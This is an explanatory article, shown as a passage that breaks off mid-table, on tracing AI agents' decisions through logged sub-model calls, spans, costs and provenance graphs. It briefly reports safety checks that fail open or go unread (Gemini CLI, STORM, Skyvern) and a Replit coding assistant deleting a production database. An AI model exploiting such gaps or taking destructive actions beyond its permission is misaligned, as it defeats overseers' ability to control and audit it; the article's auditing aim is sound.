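# Tracing an AI agent's decision back through its calls to other models

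## Agents that call other models

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions step by step, using tools and often other models. For example, a coding agent edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine, and a personal assistant reads messages and acts on its owner's accounts. When someone asks why an agent did something, the explanation is rarely in one place, because the model that made the decision usually worked from text that other models had produced earlier in the same run. Tracing the decision means working backwards through the log of those calls to the step and document that led to it.

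A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about a short word or part of one, and vendors bill by the token. Everything a model reads in one call is its context, which includes the instructions, the history so far, any documents and the results of tools. The model has no other information except what it learned in training. The harness is the ordinary code around the models that assembles prompts, sends calls, runs tools and passes results on. The root model holds the overall task and gives the final decision. A sub-model call is one request to a model during that task, and its output returns to the root model, the harness or another call. The request may go to a cheaper model or to a second copy of the root model. The trace is the log of everything that happened in one run. Each operation has its own record in the trace, called a span, and the spans form a call tree that shows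 which operation started which.

Agents call other models mostly because contexts are finite. GPT-5, the OpenAI model used in several of the experiments below, takes at most 272,000 tokens, and models answer worse on long prompts well before they reach their limit. Contracts that don't fit into one context have to be split across several calls, and in each call a model reads one part and reports on it. Other calls check something, such as whether a proposed action breaks a rule. In either case, the deciding model relies on other models' accounts of material it never read itself.

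### Where the calls come from

A programmer writes some calls directly into the harness's code, deciding in advance when the program will ask a model something. For example, STORM, an open-source research system, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate before accepting it, and requests either "Yes." or "No." with a numbered reason. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code checks whether the reply begins with "No" and approves everything else, including a lowercase "no" and a refusal to answer. Calls like this are still the easiest to trace, because an investigator can read the source code and know, before opening any log, which calls a run could contain and where each output goes.

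A sub-agent is harder to follow. The root model describes a task in words, and a new agent with its own context and tools works on it. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents by their source code, found five that can do this, through quite different mechanisms. Codex CLI gives the model tools for starting a sub-agent, sending it further input, waiting for it and closing it, so the model chooses what to delegate and when. OpenCode offers a few specialised roles, and its harness fixes which tools each role may use. Mistral Vibe, one of the eleven systems in *Harness Engineering* (2026), is at the simpler end of the range. The parent starts one sub-agent with an empty message history, waits until it finishes, and receives the sub-agent's messages and summaries of its tool results.

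In many designs less than that comes back. The system that *LCM* (2026) describes keeps all of a sub-agent's tool calls private to it and returns only the final answer. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, put the barest version in formal terms. Let *y* be the text in the parent's context up to the call, *q* the subtask and *a* the answer. The child starts with *q* as its whole context. When it finishes, the parent carries on with

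*y* followed by *a*.

The parent's context now contains the answer, but not the child's reasoning or the wording of *q* (a variant in the same paper keeps *q* as well). The intermediate text is deliberately discarded to keep each context short, and Yang and colleagues prove that nested calls of this kind can solve problems that a single sequence of the same length cannot. But this makes the root model's context a poor record of the run, because what the sub-agent read and did is preserved only if the harness recorded it. OpenHands, another of the five agents in *Inside the Scaffold*, does this with almost no extra work, since its sub-agents' actions go through the same event stream as all its others and are saved in the same history.

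In the remaining approach, the root model writes a program that makes the calls. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, first published in December 2025) is the clearest example. Its harness stores the long input as a variable in a Python session, never in the root model's context, and gives the root model the input's length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The root model then writes code that inspects the variable, splits it and sends the pieces to other models, and it can do this in a loop. The answers are stored in further variables. The root model reads back only what its code prints, which the harness truncates. In the main GPT-5 experiments, GPT-5 was the root model and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the sub-model calls.

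The number of calls is not fixed in this arrangement. On one simple counting task, Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-Coder made hundreds to thousands of sub-calls as the root model, while GPT-5 makes on the order of ten. Qwen3-Coder had written a function that made one call per line of the input, a list of about 3,200 trivia questions. It got the right answer, probably with far more calls than it needed. Zhang and colleagues also had to add a line to its instructions telling it to use sub-calls sparingly. They present the example as an illustration and warn that their examples are not comprehensive, so the ratio should not be read as a property of the two models. An agent like this can still produce a trace with too many calls to read by hand.

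Later systems call whole agents where Zhang and colleagues mostly used bare model calls. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026), the root model writes a script that starts one sub-agent per entry of a long document. Each sub-agent has its own files and tools and can start sub-agents of its own, down to a default depth of three. One test document has 1,772 entries. The root model receives only the combined printout once all the sub-agents have finished, not their reasoning, tool calls or file changes. People accept this limit because the design can improve accuracy. On 199 long-document questions, it scored 81.4% with GPT-5, against a published 71.8% for a single coding agent on the same model.

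Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code also offers this design, under the name "dynamic workflows". According to its documentation, with ordinary sub-agents Claude decides turn by turn what to start next, and every result enters a context. With a workflow, Claude writes a script, the intermediate results stay in the script's variables, and only the final answer reaches Claude's context. Claude Code saves each run's script to a file. This file matters for tracing because it contains the plan for the calls, which are not listed in the product's source code or the root model's context.

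### How much the calls decide

This matters more because some sub-model calls do more than draft text for people to read. Weng and colleagues give the best available measure of how often this happens. They located all 496 call sites in 40 popular open-source agentic systems. A call site is a place in the code that sends a request to a model and receives the reply. Because one reply can serve several purposes, they split the replies into 917 separate outputs and followed each one to the code that uses it.

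Of the 917 outputs, 437 (48%) reach control flow or execution, meaning that the output determines which operation the program performs next or the program runs it as code. This holds for 90% of the outputs in which a model selects an action or a tool, and for 35% of those in which it writes open-ended text. Open-ended outputs are so common that they still make up 175 of the 437 (40%). When a reply names a file, the coding agent Aider, for instance, adds that file to its conversation. The assistant Khoj runs Python that a model has written, though in a sandbox.

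People don't see most of the outputs before they take effect. Of all outputs, 71% go only to the program or another model, as do 73% of those that reach a decision. In six systems, the output of one call feeds the next in a chain, which is up to 12 steps long in STORM. Counting outputs that reach a decision only through such a chain raises the share that reach one from 48% to 54%.

The figure needs some care, for four reasons:

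- It describes what can happen. An output counts if there is a path in the code from it to a decision, whether or not it changes anything in a given run.

- It counts places in the code. A site inside a loop that fires a thousand times weighs as much as one that fires once.

- Weng and colleagues picked systems in which a model takes part in decisions at run time, and left out plain chatbots. So 48% is no estimate for AI products in general, and even among the coding agents in the sample the share runs from 0% to 100%.

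- The sites include the root model's own choices of what to do next. The outputs closest to a sub-model call that settles something are those where a model judges or scores and the program branches on the verdict. There are 72 of these, at 50 sites in 17 systems.

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional policy check that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The check returns "allow" if the reply is empty, the code cannot parse it, or the request fails. In total, five of the function's six exit paths allow the action. A log that stores only the verdict would therefore record "allow" both for actions a model had approved and for actions no model had judged.

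### One decision and three questions

The following case is invented, and the later sections keep returning to it. A company uses an agent to decide whether to pay its suppliers' invoices. An invoice arrives for 48,000 euros. The contract with that supplier caps the charge at 40,000 euros, in a clause on page 31. The agent pays in full, after four calls:

| Call | What it reads | Tokens in | Tokens out | What it returns |
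|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The invoice | 6,000 | 200 | The invoice's fields, including the amount |
| 2 | The contract | 30,000 | 500 | A summary that omits the cap |
| 3 | The outputs of calls 1 and 2 | 1,000 | 20 | "match" |
| 4 (root model) | The outputs of calls 1 and 3 | 3,000 | 400 | The decision to pay |

The root model's context contained its instructions, the invoice's fields and the word "match", but not the contract or the summary. Somebody in the accounts department notices the 8,000 euros and asks what went wrong. Answering them means answering three questions that need different evidence.

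A complete trace shows which calls ran, in what order, and what each call's context and output contained. An investigator can establish this without understanding how a language model works. Here, they can open call 2 and see that page 31 was among the 30,000 input tokens but the cap was not in the 500 output tokens.

What influenced the decision is less simple. The contract summary went into call 3, and call 3's verdict went into call 4, so there is a route from the missing clause to the payment. It doesn't follow that the verdict tipped the balance; perhaps the root model pays any invoice whose fields are complete. Calls that ran and counted for nothing do occur. Weng and colleagues tested Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, and found that its policy check denied a click in every run while the code that carries out clicks never read the denial. Zhang and colleagues describe a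 run in which Qwen3-Coder built up an answer through sub-model calls in its first step and stored it in a variable. It then went over the same ground several more times and finally wrote out a different answer, which was wrong. The trace of that run is full of calls that look as if they produced the result. (Influence is also separate from support, since an output can sway a decision that the underlying documents contradict.)

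The last question is why the model judged as it did, for example why call 2 left out the cap. The prompt may have asked only about delivery dates, or the text of page 31 may have been garbled. An investigator can check both, because the recorded context includes the prompt and the page. But the model may have left out the clause even though the instructions were fine and the page was legible. The cause then lies in the computation that turned the 30,000 tokens into the 500, which an ordinary log of calls does not capture. Some models write out reasoning before they answer, and a log can keep that text, but it is uncertain how far the text reflects what determined the answer.

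## The record of one call, from its prompt to its cost

An investigator can only establish what happened in a run from what the harness wrote down about each call. For the contract summary in the invoice case (call 2), a sufficient span would look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Value in call 2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | run-0417 | Which run does the call belong to? |
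| Own identifier | span-2 | Which call is this? |
| Parent identifier | span-0 (the whole run) | Which operation started it? |
| Model requested | helper | Which model did the harness ask for? |
| Model that responded | helper-2026-03-02 | Which version wrote the output? |
| Settings | Temperature 0, at most 2,000 output tokens | Under what conditions did it run? |
| Context as sent | The instructions and the whole contract | What could the model know? |
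| Tool definitions | None | What could it do besides answer? |
| Output | The 500-token summary | What did it pass on? |
| Stop reason | "stop" | Did it finish, or did something cut it off? |
| Start and end | 14:02:07 to 14:02:19 | What had already happened by then? |
| Token counts | 30,000 in, 500 out | How much did it read and write? |

Most of these fields take up a few bytes. The context, the tool definitions and the output are large, and common logging tools leave them out by default.

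### Which operation started the call

Each span stores its own identifier and its parent's, so a program can rebuild the call tree by joining each span to its parent. In the invoice run, one span covers the whole run, and the four calls are its direct children because the harness started each of them. If the root model had handed the contract to a sub-agent, call 2 would be a child of the sub-agent's span, which would be a child of the run's span.

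Without parent identifiers, an investigator has to guess the call structure from timestamps. That works for four calls in a row, but not for a harness like that of Lumer and colleagues, which starts one sub-agent per entry of a long document, because calls from different sub-agents can overlap and look alike. Even a perfect call tree doesn't show what input each call received. Calls 2 and 3 are siblings in the invoice tree, although call 3's input included the summary that call 2 produced.

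The harness has to supply these identifiers because a model's server receives each request separately. NVIDIA's *Agent Tracing* describes how this works with Dynamo, the company's software for running models on servers. The harness can attach to each request an identifier for the whole run, one for a single chain of reasoning and tool use within the run (a "trajectory"), and one for the parent trajectory. Dynamo then copies them into its record of the request. The identifiers link trajectories, not single calls, so an investigator who had only these could see that a planner started a researcher, but not which of the planner's calls did it.

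### Which model answered, and what it had read

The model name in a request is often an alias, which the vendor switches to a newer version from time to time. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard for logging model calls, therefore has separate fields for the model requested (for example, "gpt-4") and the model that responded ("gpt-4-0613"). In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) reproduced the recursive system of Zhang and colleagues with newer models, and called DeepSeek v3.2 by the name "deepseek-chat", which contains no version. Somebody who finds only such an alias in a log six months later can't tell which version wrote the output, and may re-run the call on a different model without noticing.

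Settings matter for the same reason. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and the output limit caps the answer's length. Some vendors also accept a seed, a number meant to make the random choices repeatable, though OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result.

Most investigations depend on the context, which is the text that the harness sent to the model. If the log of the invoice run held only outputs, nobody could tell whether the summary lacks the cap because the model read page 31 and left the clause out, or because the harness sent only the first 30 pages.

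That text includes the tool definitions, in which the harness gives the model each available tool's name, purpose and parameters. They are easy to forget because they rarely change, but they help locate a fault. If the root model had a tool for opening the contract and didn't use it, the fault is probably in its instructions or judgement, whereas if it had no such tool, whoever designed the agent is at fault.

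The stop reason is a single word that can show whether an output limit cut a response short. Call 2 ended with "stop", so the model ended the summary itself. If the stop reason had been "length" with an output limit of 500 tokens, the summary would have broken off partway through the contract, and the limit would explain the missing clause. The recorded reason can depend on which layer of software wrote it. In NVIDIA's example record, the same request has the finish reason "tool_calls" and the backend finish reason "stop", because Dynamo recognises a tool call in the model's text and changes the finish reason to match.

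A call's start and end times limit what it can have read. For example, call 3 can't have used a summary that arrived after call 3 began. The times also give a rough measure of unlogged work. NVIDIA points out that a trajectory runs one step at a time, so the gap between the end of one model call and the arrival of the next is the time spent on tools and harness code, even if the harness reports no tool events. Splitting that gap into tool time and harness time requires a separate record of the tools.

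### When the stored prompt differs from the one the model read

Many applications do store prompts, but store them too early, before the harness has finished changing them.

Templates are the most common case. A programmer writes the instructions once, with gaps for the contract or the user's question, and the harness fills the gaps for every call. If the log keeps just the template's name and the values, an investigator can rebuild the prompt only if nobody has edited the template since. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's list of log fields, includes one for a prompt's name, with the example "analyze-code". An investigator can use the name to find all calls that used a template, but the log still needs the prompt's text.

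As a long conversation nears the model's context limit, the harness drops old messages or replaces them with a summary. The application's database still holds the full conversation, so an investigator who reads it there will assume the model had information it no longer had. If another model wrote the summary, that was also a sub-model call and needs its own span, because the summary determined which information from the older messages reached the root model.

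Client libraries commonly retry a request after a timeout or a server error, and these retries appear to the harness above as one slow call. Other retries change the prompt, as when the harness can't parse a reply and sends the request again with the error message added. A log with one span per intended call would keep the last reply and lose the one that caused the retry. Every attempt should have its own span under the same parent.

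Fallback does the most damage to a record because it can change both the model and the prompt. When the preferred model is overloaded, a harness may send the request to another model. If that model has a lower prompt limit, the harness may also cut the contract to fit. An investigator who relied on the configuration file would then be wrong about both the model and the prompt.

Outputs also change on the way back. In Wang's reproduction, the Kimi K2 model wrapped its reasoning in tags that the framework's parser couldn't handle, so every recursive run with that model failed. Wang fixed this by removing the tagged text before parsing. Only a log written before that step would include the reasoning.

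The remedy is to log each attempt at the last point before the request leaves the program, and each reply at the first point after it comes back. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, finds that most logging systems work inside the agent's framework, through hooks or wrappers around its functions. A smaller group intercepts traffic from outside. AgentSight, for instance, captures exchanges with the model at the point where the program encrypts them, and also monitors the program's effects on the operating system. Interception from outside captures what the program actually sent, but matching each request to the agent and step that made it takes extra work. Few of the systems combine the two approaches.

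### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose formats many companies already use to follow requests through ordinary software. Its conventions for generative AI fix the names of span types and their fields, so that one vendor's tool can read another's traces. They define spans for calling a model, executing a tool and retrieving documents, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for creating and invoking an agent. Each span links to its parent as it does elsewhere in OpenTelemetry, so an agent's run is an "invoke_agent" span with model and tool spans below it.

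The conventions grade each field by how strongly they ask for it:

| Grade | Fields for a model call (selection) |
|---|---|
| Required | Kind of operation, provider |
| Required under some condition | Model requested, conversation identifier, seed, type of error |
| Recommended | Model that responded, stop reasons, temperature and other settings, token counts |
| Only if somebody opts in | Instructions, messages sent, messages returned, tool definitions |

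A program can follow the conventions and record none of the text. OpenTelemetry tells makers of logging tools not to capture instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they are often large and may contain personal data. A default trace of the invoice run would show four calls with their models, times and token counts, but not the contract, the summary or the word "match". A tool span on default settings would name the payment tool but not the amount. Dynamo's trace also omits prompts and replies by default, and it never stores a tool call's arguments. NVIDIA calls the trace "best-effort profiling data, not an audit log". It offers a separate audit output for the text, which the user can match to the trace by request identifier.

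OpenTelemetry describes two ways to record the text of messages. The first puts the messages on the spans themselves, which it considers best suited to settings such as testing, where volumes are manageable and privacy rules either don't apply or don't prevent it. The second, which it recommends for production, stores the text elsewhere and puts a reference on the span, so that access to the timings and access to the contents can be given to different people. An investigator then needs both stores, and the second must still exist. The conventions list a common form for the reference as still to be defined.

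Some text can be missing even when capture is switched on. The conventions let tools filter or shorten messages, and let an application's own code alter them before they reach the span. The record of a retrieved document needs only an identifier and a relevance score. If the company has since replaced the file behind that identifier, the trace leads to a contract that the model never read. The provider field can also be wrong. Many services accept requests in OpenAI's format, and the logging tool fills in the provider from the information it has, so a log may show "openai" for a model from another company. The conventions suggest comparing the field with the model names and the server's address.

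In April 2026 the conventions still had the status "Development", meaning that fields could change. The June 2026 list of fields includes some that the April page on model calls lacks, such as a count of reasoning tokens. Logging tools built on version 1.36.0 or earlier are supposed to keep using the old field names until a user opts in to the new ones. Two logs from the same month can therefore store the same number under different names, "prompt_tokens" and "input_tokens", and a script that searches for only one name would miss the number in the other log.

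### How much six vendor formats preserve

A standard's list of fields shows what a trace could contain. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, May 2026) is a pilot study that tried to measure what an investigator can recover from actual formats. It scores a trace on seven properties of a decision: its inputs, the policy behind it, who was operating the agent, what the agent had permission to do, the model's reasoning, the action, and the state of things afterwards. Each property scores 1 if the trace contains it in full, 0.5 if in part and 0 if not at all. Solozobov also wrote the open-source tool that assigns the scores.

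| Format | Score | Missing or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Agents | 85.7% | Reasoning |
| OpenAI Agents | 85.7% | Reasoning |
| LangSmith | 71.4% | Reasoning, state afterwards |
| Anthropic tool use | 71.4% | Reasoning, policy |
| OpenTelemetry on Google's Vertex | 42.9% | Reasoning, policy, permission, state afterwards |
| Model Context Protocol | 42.9% | Reasoning, policy, operator; inputs and state afterwards in part |

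All six formats preserved the action in full, but none preserved the reasoning. Three contained the policy behind the action, which an auditor would usually ask about next, and the other three omitted it. For comparison, Solozobov scored the public record of a July 2025 incident in which a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database. That record also scored 42.9%. It contains the deletion but not the permission under which the agent acted.

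These percentages are weak evidence about the vendors because each format had only one trace, a short example handwritten with placeholder data to demonstrate the tool. One person classified the traces, with no second annotator. The scores also depend on what each example's writer chose to include. Bedrock gets credit for the policy because its example includes a step that names one, "refund-policy-v3". The OpenTelemetry example got full marks for inputs, but an installation on default settings presumably would not, because it doesn't log prompts. Solozobov acknowledges these limits, declines to rank the vendors, and notes that real traces could score higher or lower.

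The missing reasoning is partly a matter of definition too. Solozobov counts only the model's own deliberation, and excludes the step-by-step events that some vendors publish, such as Bedrock's record of which tool the agent selected. Still, the survey by Wang and colleagues points the same way from a different direction. They compare 16 approaches to agent logging, and find that inputs, outputs, timings and token counts are common while reasoning and permissions appear in fewer. Their explanation is sensible. A logging tool can observe a request as it passes, but somebody has to expose the reasoning or attach the permission before there is anything to log. (What a vendor does expose may also be a summary, or encrypted.)

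### What the calls cost

The token counts allow an investigator to work out what each call cost. For the invoice run, take invented prices of $0.50 per million tokens in and $2 per million out for the helper model that made calls 1 to 3, and $5 and $25 for the root model:

| Call | Input | Output | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (invoice fields) | $0.003 | $0.0004 | $0.0034 | 8% |
| 2 (contract summary) | $0.015 | $0.001 | $0.016 | 36% |
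| 3 (the check) | $0.0005 | $0.00004 | $0.00054 | 1% |
| 4 (root model) | $0.015 | $0.010 | $0.025 | 56% |

The run cost about $0.045. Call 3 accounts for about 1% of that, yet its one-word verdict was the only thing in the root model's context that derived from the contract. If any helper call determined the decision, it was most likely this one. An investigator who started with the most expensive calls, the usual way to look for waste, would reach call 3 last, because cost measures how much text a model handled, not how much its answer affected the payment decision.

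*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026), a survey of work on the resources agents use and the results they get, separates each event's resource use, price and risk. Liu and Li point out that low token use does not limit risk, because a wrong write or a deletion takes few tokens. In the invoice case, a run that cost less than five cents lost 8,000 euros. They also treat an event's contribution to the outcome as a separate quantity, and estimating it requires a re-run with the event changed.

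#### Cached and reasoning tokens

Real bills are harder to reproduce than the table suggests. Vendors keep the processed beginning of a recent prompt in a cache, and charge a different, usually much lower, price for tokens they can reuse. Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, the input count *I* already includes the tokens read from the cache, *R*, and those written to it, *W*. With *O* output tokens, the cost of a call is

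*a*(*I* − *R* − *W*) + *bR* + *cW* + *dO*,

where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the prices of ordinary input, cache reads, cache writes and output. Suppose that 24,000 of call 2's 30,000 input tokens came from the cache, at a tenth of the normal price. The call then costs $0.0052 instead of $0.016. A program that takes the 24,000 to be on top of the 30,000, and charges the full price for all of them, arrives at $0.028.

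Reasoning tokens can lead to the same mistake on the output side. Vendors generally bill a model's written reasoning as output. OpenTelemetry includes these tokens in the output total, and the June 2026 list also counts them separately. If 300 of the root model's 400 output tokens were reasoning, adding the two counts would give 700 tokens and raise the calculated cost from $0.025 to $0.0325. The separate count is also useful when a log stores an answer of 100 tokens but the vendor charged for 400, because the investigator then knows that the model wrote 300 tokens that the stored answer doesn't contain.

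An agent's harness sends the history again with every call, so in long runs most of the cost comes from rereading cached text. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, the twentieth call reads 40,000, but the twenty calls together read 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000. Liu and Li cite TraceLab, a study of agent traces in which cached prefixes made up about 59.5% of the total estimated cost. They also report that in coding agents the final answer is a small fraction of the tokens. The large share of cost that goes to repeated text is one more reason not to judge importance by cost.

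#### Adding up the tree

Parent spans can also cause double counting. A framework may set an agent span's token counts to the totals for everything the agent did. The invoice run's top span would then show 40,000 tokens in and 1,120 out, the sum of its four children, and adding up all five spans would give 80,000 and 2,240.

Pricing the top span is no better, since it has a single field for the requested model while the calls below it used two. At the root model's prices, the totals come to $0.228, five times the true cost. The safe method is to add up the prices of the individual model calls, and to use an agent span's total only where nobody recorded the calls beneath it, as can happen when a sub-agent runs on another company's servers. Comparing the two figures is still useful, because if the parent's total is larger than the sum of its children, some of the children are probably missing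 from the trace.

The conventions have no field for money. That seems right to me for a standard, but it leaves the investigator to calculate the cost, and the same token counts cost different amounts at different dates and under different contracts. Liu and Li's ledger therefore fixes the model version, the date of the price list and the billing rules. An investigator can't check a log that stores only a dollar figure, and needs the old price list to calculate the cost from one that stores only token counts.

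### What the counts do reveal

Token counts are useful for spotting calls that shouldn't have happened or that happened differently from what the code suggests, most plainly in a loop. Wang tested DeepSeek v3.2 on finding a phrase in a long text. When asked directly, the model took 3.6 seconds on average and was 100% accurate. As a recursive agent of the kind Zhang and colleagues built, it took 89.3 seconds and was 85% accurate. When its sub-model calls could also make recursive calls, it took 344.5 seconds and was 70% accurate.

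Token use fell from 25,200 to 20,100 between the two recursive set-ups, while the time nearly quadrupled. Wang attributes this to some runs crashing early and others getting stuck making small calls one after another. In one run on a harder counting task, the model took 741.5 seconds but used only 11,715 tokens. According to the logs, it was launching new calls to verify answers it had already extracted. An alarm on elapsed time or on the number of calls under one parent would have caught this, but an alarm on spending would not. The averages come from 20 samples per condition and a single run of each, so the exact ratios mean little, but a rise from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds is hard to attribute to chance.

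Token counts can also reveal that the harness cut a prompt short. If call 2's span had shown 12,000 tokens in instead of 30,000, the investigator would know that most of the contract never reached the model, even if the log contained no text. This may be the best use of a default OpenTelemetry trace.

A switch to a different model shows up in a call's cost. If the helper model was overloaded and the harness sent call 3 to the root model instead, the token counts would hardly change, but the call would cost $0.0055 instead of $0.00054, about ten times as much. Retries can also show up in the bill, because vendors may charge for an attempt whose reply the harness threw away. If the vendor's bill lists five requests for the invoice run and the trace has four, the investigator should find the fifth before relying on the other four.

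## Linking the records and following them back from the decision

A call tree shows what started each call but not which outputs that call read, so an investigator can't use it to trace the payment back to the contract summary. The chain of parent identifiers from call 4 ends at the span for the whole run.

A call tree can also suggest connections that didn't exist. In Skyvern, the browser agent whose policy check denied clicks but whose clicking code never read the denials, a tree would show the checks and clicks in a sensible order, as if the checks controlled the clicks. Some logging products still build their diagrams from this structure. For example, Langfuse can infer its agent graphs from the types and nesting of logged operations, according to *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026).

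To follow a decision back, an investigator needs a provenance graph, which links each output to the call that produced it and each call to its input texts.

### Entities, activities and agents

People tracked the origins of scientific data long before language models, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a standard vocabulary for it called PROV. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines the data model, in which an entity is a thing such as a contract, a prompt or a model's answer. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities, so a sub-model call is an activity. An agent in PROV "bears responsibility for an activity or the existence of an entity", as the metadata organisation Dublin Core puts it. It can be an AI agent, a person or a company.

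Three relations do most of the work:

| Relation | Links | Example from the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity to an entity it read | Call 3 used the contract summary |
| wasGeneratedBy | An entity to the activity that produced it | The summary wasGeneratedBy call 2 |
| wasDerivedFrom | An entity to an earlier entity that it transforms | The summary wasDerivedFrom the contract |

All three point back in time, from the later thing to the earlier one. Adding the tool call that sent the money, the first two relations describe the invoice run in ten lines:

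```
payment            wasGeneratedBy   payment tool call
payment tool call  used             decision
decision           wasGeneratedBy   call 4
call 4             used             invoice fields, "match"
"match"            wasGeneratedBy   call 3
call 3             used             invoice fields, contract summary
contract summary   wasGeneratedBy   call 2
call 2             used             contract
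invoice fields     wasGeneratedBy   call 1
call 1             used             invoice
```

(A full graph would also have an entity for each call's instructions, because the fault may lie there.)

The third relation, wasDerivedFrom, is a stronger claim than the other two together. The harness can record that call 3 used the summary and generated "match", but not whether the summary's content influenced the verdict. A model that ignored the summary and wrote "match" by default would leave the same two links. A log can therefore record used and wasGeneratedBy as facts, but somebody has to judge whether wasDerivedFrom holds.

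Entities also need versions. Suppose a coding agent reads a file, edits it and reads it again. If the graph has a single entity for the file, the first read appears to depend on the edit that came after it. Giving each version its own entity avoids this, and so does checking that a call never uses something generated after the call started.

### The backward trace

With these links in place, finding everything behind a decision is a simple search. The program keeps a set of items it has found and a list of items it still has to look up:

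```
backward_trace(start):
    found   = {start}
    waiting = [start]
    while waiting is not empty:
        x = remove the first item from waiting
        if x is an activity:
            earlier = everything x used
        else if the log has an activity that generated x:
            earlier = that activity
        else:
            earlier = nothing
            mark x as "outside source" or "origin unknown"
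        for each y in earlier that is not yet in found:
            add y to found and to waiting
    return found
```

The program starts from the payment and finds the payment tool call, then the decision, then call 4. Call 4 used two entities, the invoice fields and "match". The fields lead to call 1 and from there to the invoice, which came from outside the run, so that branch ends. "Match" leads to call 3, which used the invoice fields (already found) and the contract summary. The summary leads to call 2 and then to the contract, where the second branch ends. The program has looked up twelve items and followed twelve links. Because it looks up each item only once, the work grows in proportion to the size of the graph, even when a run contains loops.

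The investigator now has the path that was missing from the call tree and can read the text at each step. Page 31 of the contract contains the cap, but the next text, the summary, doesn't.

A trace from the payment leaves out calls that aren't linked to it, directly or indirectly. If the agent had also asked a model to draft an email to the supplier, no link would lead from the payment to that draft, and the investigator wouldn't need to read it. A trace from a click would also leave out the Skyvern checks, since the clicking code never used them. Their absence matters because it means the safeguard wasn't connected.

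The two marks in the pseudocode matter when a link is missing. If the harness had failed to log which call generated the summary, the search would stop there, and the summary would look like a document from outside the run. An investigator could then conclude that the company had given the agent a bad summary. Harnesses can prevent this by marking outside documents when they enter the run, so that any other entity without a generating call counts as a gap in the log.

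Some questions need only part of the trace. *ProvCards* (2026) describes a record system for scientific workflows, and its worked example is a query to find how a program processed a dataset before looking for outliers. The query starts at the outlier step, follows that step's inputs back to the activity that produced them and to that activity's own inputs, and returns only that part of the graph. The search can also run forwards, with every link reversed, to find everything that a bad output reached.

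### Two systems that log agents as PROV graphs

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover AI agents in scientific workflows at US national laboratories. It represents an AI agent as a kind of PROV agent, and each tool run and model request as an activity. A request uses a prompt and a model, recorded with its name, provider and temperature, and generates a response attributed to the agent. Ordinary steps such as simulations are activities in the same graph, so an investigator can trace a model's answer back to the simulation that produced the numbers in its prompt. Programmers capture this by adding one line above a tool's code and a wrapper around the model.

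Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors collect data on each printed layer, a physics model predicts how different settings would affect later layers, and another step scores the options. A tool then asks GPT-4o to choose one. Each choice is an input to the next, so one bad answer can affect the rest of the part.

Souza and colleagues give five example queries:

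- The first asks for the complete lineage of a decision. It goes from the decision to the tool that made it, then to the scores, the simulation results and the previous decision, and so on back to the sensor data and the experiment's setup.

- The second retrieves the choice at layer 2 with the scores on offer and the model's response.

- The third retrieves the prompt and response behind a surprising decision.

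- The fourth goes forward from a decision to the later ones it fed.

- The last looks for the origin of faulty data and then for everything it reached.

An investigator would ask these questions, and the graph has the links to answer them. But Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary, and it is a demonstration. They used a workflow that imitates the real one because the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. They report no figures on how often the answers are complete or correct.

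The second system logs a minimal coding agent that Aryan and Ekaputra (2026) built for *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*. The agent follows a fixed flowchart: run the tests, analyse the errors, apply a fix, check the result. Each action's record holds the tool, the status, the files involved and, if a policy blocked the action, the reason and the policy's identifier. The "why" query lists the chain of actions in a run, the "why-not" query lists blocked actions with their reasons, and the "impact" query looks for later actions that involved the same file.

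The why-not query is the most useful of these, because ordinary logs often record only whether an action was accepted or rejected. In the paper's example, a developer learns that the agent's shell command failed because of a rule against network commands. But the query only works for actions the agent attempted. A developer couldn't use it to find out why the invoice agent never asked a person about the 48,000 euros, because an action the agent never considered leaves no record, and the query returns an empty list.

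Aryan and Ekaputra plan to test how accurately such queries reconstruct what an agent did by comparing the answers with labelled runs. They haven't done this yet, but they have measured query speed. Over 50 repetitions, the median query time was 12.7 milliseconds for "why", 30.6 for "why-not" and 12.9 for "impact". The graphs came from one small Python project with failing tests, and the largest file held 2,058 elementary statements. Query time is clearly no obstacle at that size, but these measurements are little evidence of how long queries would take on a run with thousands of sub-agents.

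Two design choices worry me more than speed. First, the "why" query follows wasInformedBy, a link between two activities that the documentation of prov, a Python library for the standard, lists under "communication". This system gives each action such a link to the action before it, whether or not the later action read anything from the earlier one, so the query returns a chronology. In Aryan and Ekaputra's sample trace, the blocked shell command links back to a run of the tests, with no sign that the test results prompted the command. Second, the system records edited files with the relation "used", so a program can't tell from the link alone whether an action read a file or changed it. Aryan and Ekaputra acknowledge that their impact query doesn't capture the full dependence between steps.

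### How a link gets into the graph, and how it goes wrong

A backward trace is only as good as its links, and links come from sources of very different quality. A second survey from 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, which covers 71 works on tracing agents, proposes storing the origin of each link along with the link. The main options are these:

| Who makes the link | When it misleads | What it misses |
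|---|---|---|
| The harness, as it builds the prompt | The model ignored the input | Text that arrived by a route the harness doesn't watch, such as a shared file |
| A program that matches text or times afterwards | Two outputs have the same wording | Paraphrased or shortened text |
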